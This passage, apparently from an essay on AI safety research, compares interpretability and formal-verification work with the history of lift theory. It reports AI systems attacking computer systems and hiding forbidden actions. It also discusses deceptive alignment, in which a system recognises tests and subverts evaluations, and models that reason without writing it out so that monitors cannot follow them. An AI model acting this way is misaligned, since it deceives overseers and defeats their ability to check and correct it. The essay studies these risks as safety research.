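For this reason the reply to the critics recommends short periods of operation, with a new check before each renewal. A monitor would also compare observations with the model and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two stopped matching. These precautions are sensible, but no proof gives the value of ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world, as Betz did with Joukowski's pressures.

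### Partial tools

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, the large webs of simple computing units behind modern AI. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand these networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team shifted substantially towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

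Lindsey's reasons are practical. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden, and investigators need to find out why. The team's tools can help even though nobody has a complete account of how the networks work.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is a typical example of how researchers judge such a tool. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons, the network's computing units, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An engineer can use a comparison like this to choose a method without first working out how the whole network works.

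### Trust before foundations

Engineers trusted Prandtl's theory of the finite wing before anyone had derived circulation from the viscous equations, and they had good reason to. The theory predicted the drag of one wing from measurements on another without any adjustable constants, and Prandtl had correctly expected it to fail for very short wings.

Developers could come to trust an alignment theory in the same way. Researchers might measure how often a detector misses deceptive answers from one AI model, then use the theory to predict the detector's miss rate on a model ten times as large. If several such predictions came true, and the theory also indicated when the detector would stop working, developers could reasonably rely on the theory within those limits, even without knowing why networks represent deception as they do.

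Most partial tools do not meet this standard. Shone and Dunlap's results rank several methods on the networks they tested, but do not predict how those methods will perform on a new one. In this respect, interpretability research is closer to the National Physical Laboratory's work before 1921 than to Göttingen's. The laboratory measured each new wing because nobody there had a trusted way to calculate its lift. British designers built good aircraft from such measurements, so the lack of predictions is no reason to abandon the tools. But the success of the circulation theory does not justify the same confidence in tools without a predictive theory.

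### What the critics got right

The British critics had found a real gap, since nobody could derive Kutta's value for the circulation from the viscous equations until 1970. The modern textbook chapter *Boundary Layer Flows* still calls viscosity essential for establishing the circulation, even though frictionless theory predicts much of the lift once the circulation exists.

The theory also failed at the stall, which Kutta's formula doesn't predict because the calculated lift keeps rising with the angle. A designer who had checked the formula only at 2°, 4° and 6° would have seen no sign that it would fail at 20°. Designers knew about the stall from wind tunnels and pilots.

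An alignment method could fail in a similar way. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways. They may then behave differently in new situations, so standard tests are not enough to show that widely used general systems are safe.

A simpler version of this problem arose in the theory of lift. The equations of an ideal fluid allow any amount of circulation, and Kutta needed an extra rule to pick one. Many networks can likewise fit the same training data, and alignment researchers have no equally simple rule for predicting which one training will produce. Kutta could at least compare his choice with Lilienthal's measurements. But if two networks differ only in situations that nobody has tried, existing test results cannot distinguish them.

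### Why the roles do not match

In the dispute over lift, the idealised model was the usable one, and the Cambridge critics wanted realistic equations that nobody could solve. In the theory of agents, the idealised model is AIXI, which no computer can run. Alignment theorists therefore don't correspond neatly to the Cambridge critics, or interpretability teams to Prandtl's engineers.

Demski and Garrabrant share one of Bairstow's complaints, that the standard theory omits a fundamental property of what it describes. However, Bairstow already had equations he trusted and lacked only a way to solve them. Demski and Garrabrant are still looking for their equations, so they are more like someone who studied friction in fluids before Navier.

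The work on guaranteed safety contains both attitudes. In the most ambitious version, researchers would prove that their world models follow soundly from the laws of physics, which is Bairstow's programme on a far larger scale. Other versions are closer to technical mechanics. The reply to the critics describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to model, so the simulation represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Prandtl made the same kind of simplification when he replaced a wing with a line.

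The developers of a neural network have its exact equations, and a computer works through them every time the network runs. Bairstow would have liked to be able to do this for wings, but doing it for large networks has not given anyone a complete explanation of what they do. Interpretability researchers mostly lack something like circulation, a simple quantity that summarises a complicated process and predicts the result that matters.

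### Tests that a system can recognise

Wind tunnels gave the two sides a cheap, repeatable way to check their claims. Tests of AI systems are in some ways better. A researcher with access to a network can restart it from exactly the same state thousands of times and read every number inside it, which nobody can do with air. Deciding what to measure is harder. Prandtl and Eiffel disagreed about the drag of a sphere, but both could measure it with a balance. No comparable instrument shows whether an AI system is pursuing what its makers intend.

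Unlike air, an AI system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a system detects features that occur only in the test environment and acts to subvert the evaluation. They think this is hard to rule out by experiment.

The nearest parallel in aerodynamics is the effect of the tunnel walls on the flow around a model. Glauert could calculate that effect, and experimenters could check his corrections. Anthropic's researchers have tried to remove the effect of testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this work as a case where a simple technique was more effective than complex ones. Steering is useful, but no theory gives the size of the correction, and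 researchers can't easily confirm that the steered model behaves as it would outside a test.

AI systems may be getting harder to observe as they improve. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a strong argument for tools that examine the network's internals, and it makes old test results a weaker guide to new models.

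The most dangerous AI failures may be impossible to test for. Experimenters could stall a model wing in a wind tunnel as often as they liked, and Lindemann could put a real aeroplane into a spin. But the failures that most worry Dalrymple and colleagues involve systems more capable than people, and a developer might not get a second attempt after one.

One could instead study systems only slightly more capable than today's, behind strong safeguards, and extend the tested range in small steps, much as test pilots do with a new aeroplane. This is probably the best available use of experiment, but it works only if behaviour changes gradually or there is some warning before it changes. In aerodynamics, the lift of a wing grows steadily over a range of small angles, but the drag coefficient of Eiffel's spheres fell suddenly above a certain speed.

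### Cheaper proofs and their assumptions

Rigour took a lot of labour in the 1920s, when Bairstow, Cave and Lang worked through only two cases of a flat plate. In 2026 an AI system proved that the viscous equations can break down, and a computer checked the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues had expected AI to take over much of the specialised work of proving. People would not need to understand the proofs, because they could rely on a checking program of a few hundred lines. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* now lists research on large language models (LLMs) titled "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale".

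Proofs are becoming easier to produce, which weakens one objection to proofs of safety, that they take too much expert work. Hatfield-Dodds raised a harder objection, that even a small network has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools could usefully handle. Easier proofs may help here too. Developers can also avoid part of the problem, because the proposal lets them verify a system's output, such as a program it has written, without verifying the network itself.

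A proof does not make its assumptions true, however easy it is to produce. A modern proof checker would have accepted Kutta's theorem about lift. It would also have accepted a proof that a wing starting from rest in an ideal fluid never acquires circulation, and so gets no lift in steady flight. Both theorems are correct, but people needed measurements and an understanding of friction to learn which was a good guide to real wings.

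The safety of DNA synthesis machines raises the same difficulty. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a narrower guarantee, that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. This is much more realistic to prove, and AI could make such proofs easy to produce, but biologists would still have to find out which sequences the machine must not make.
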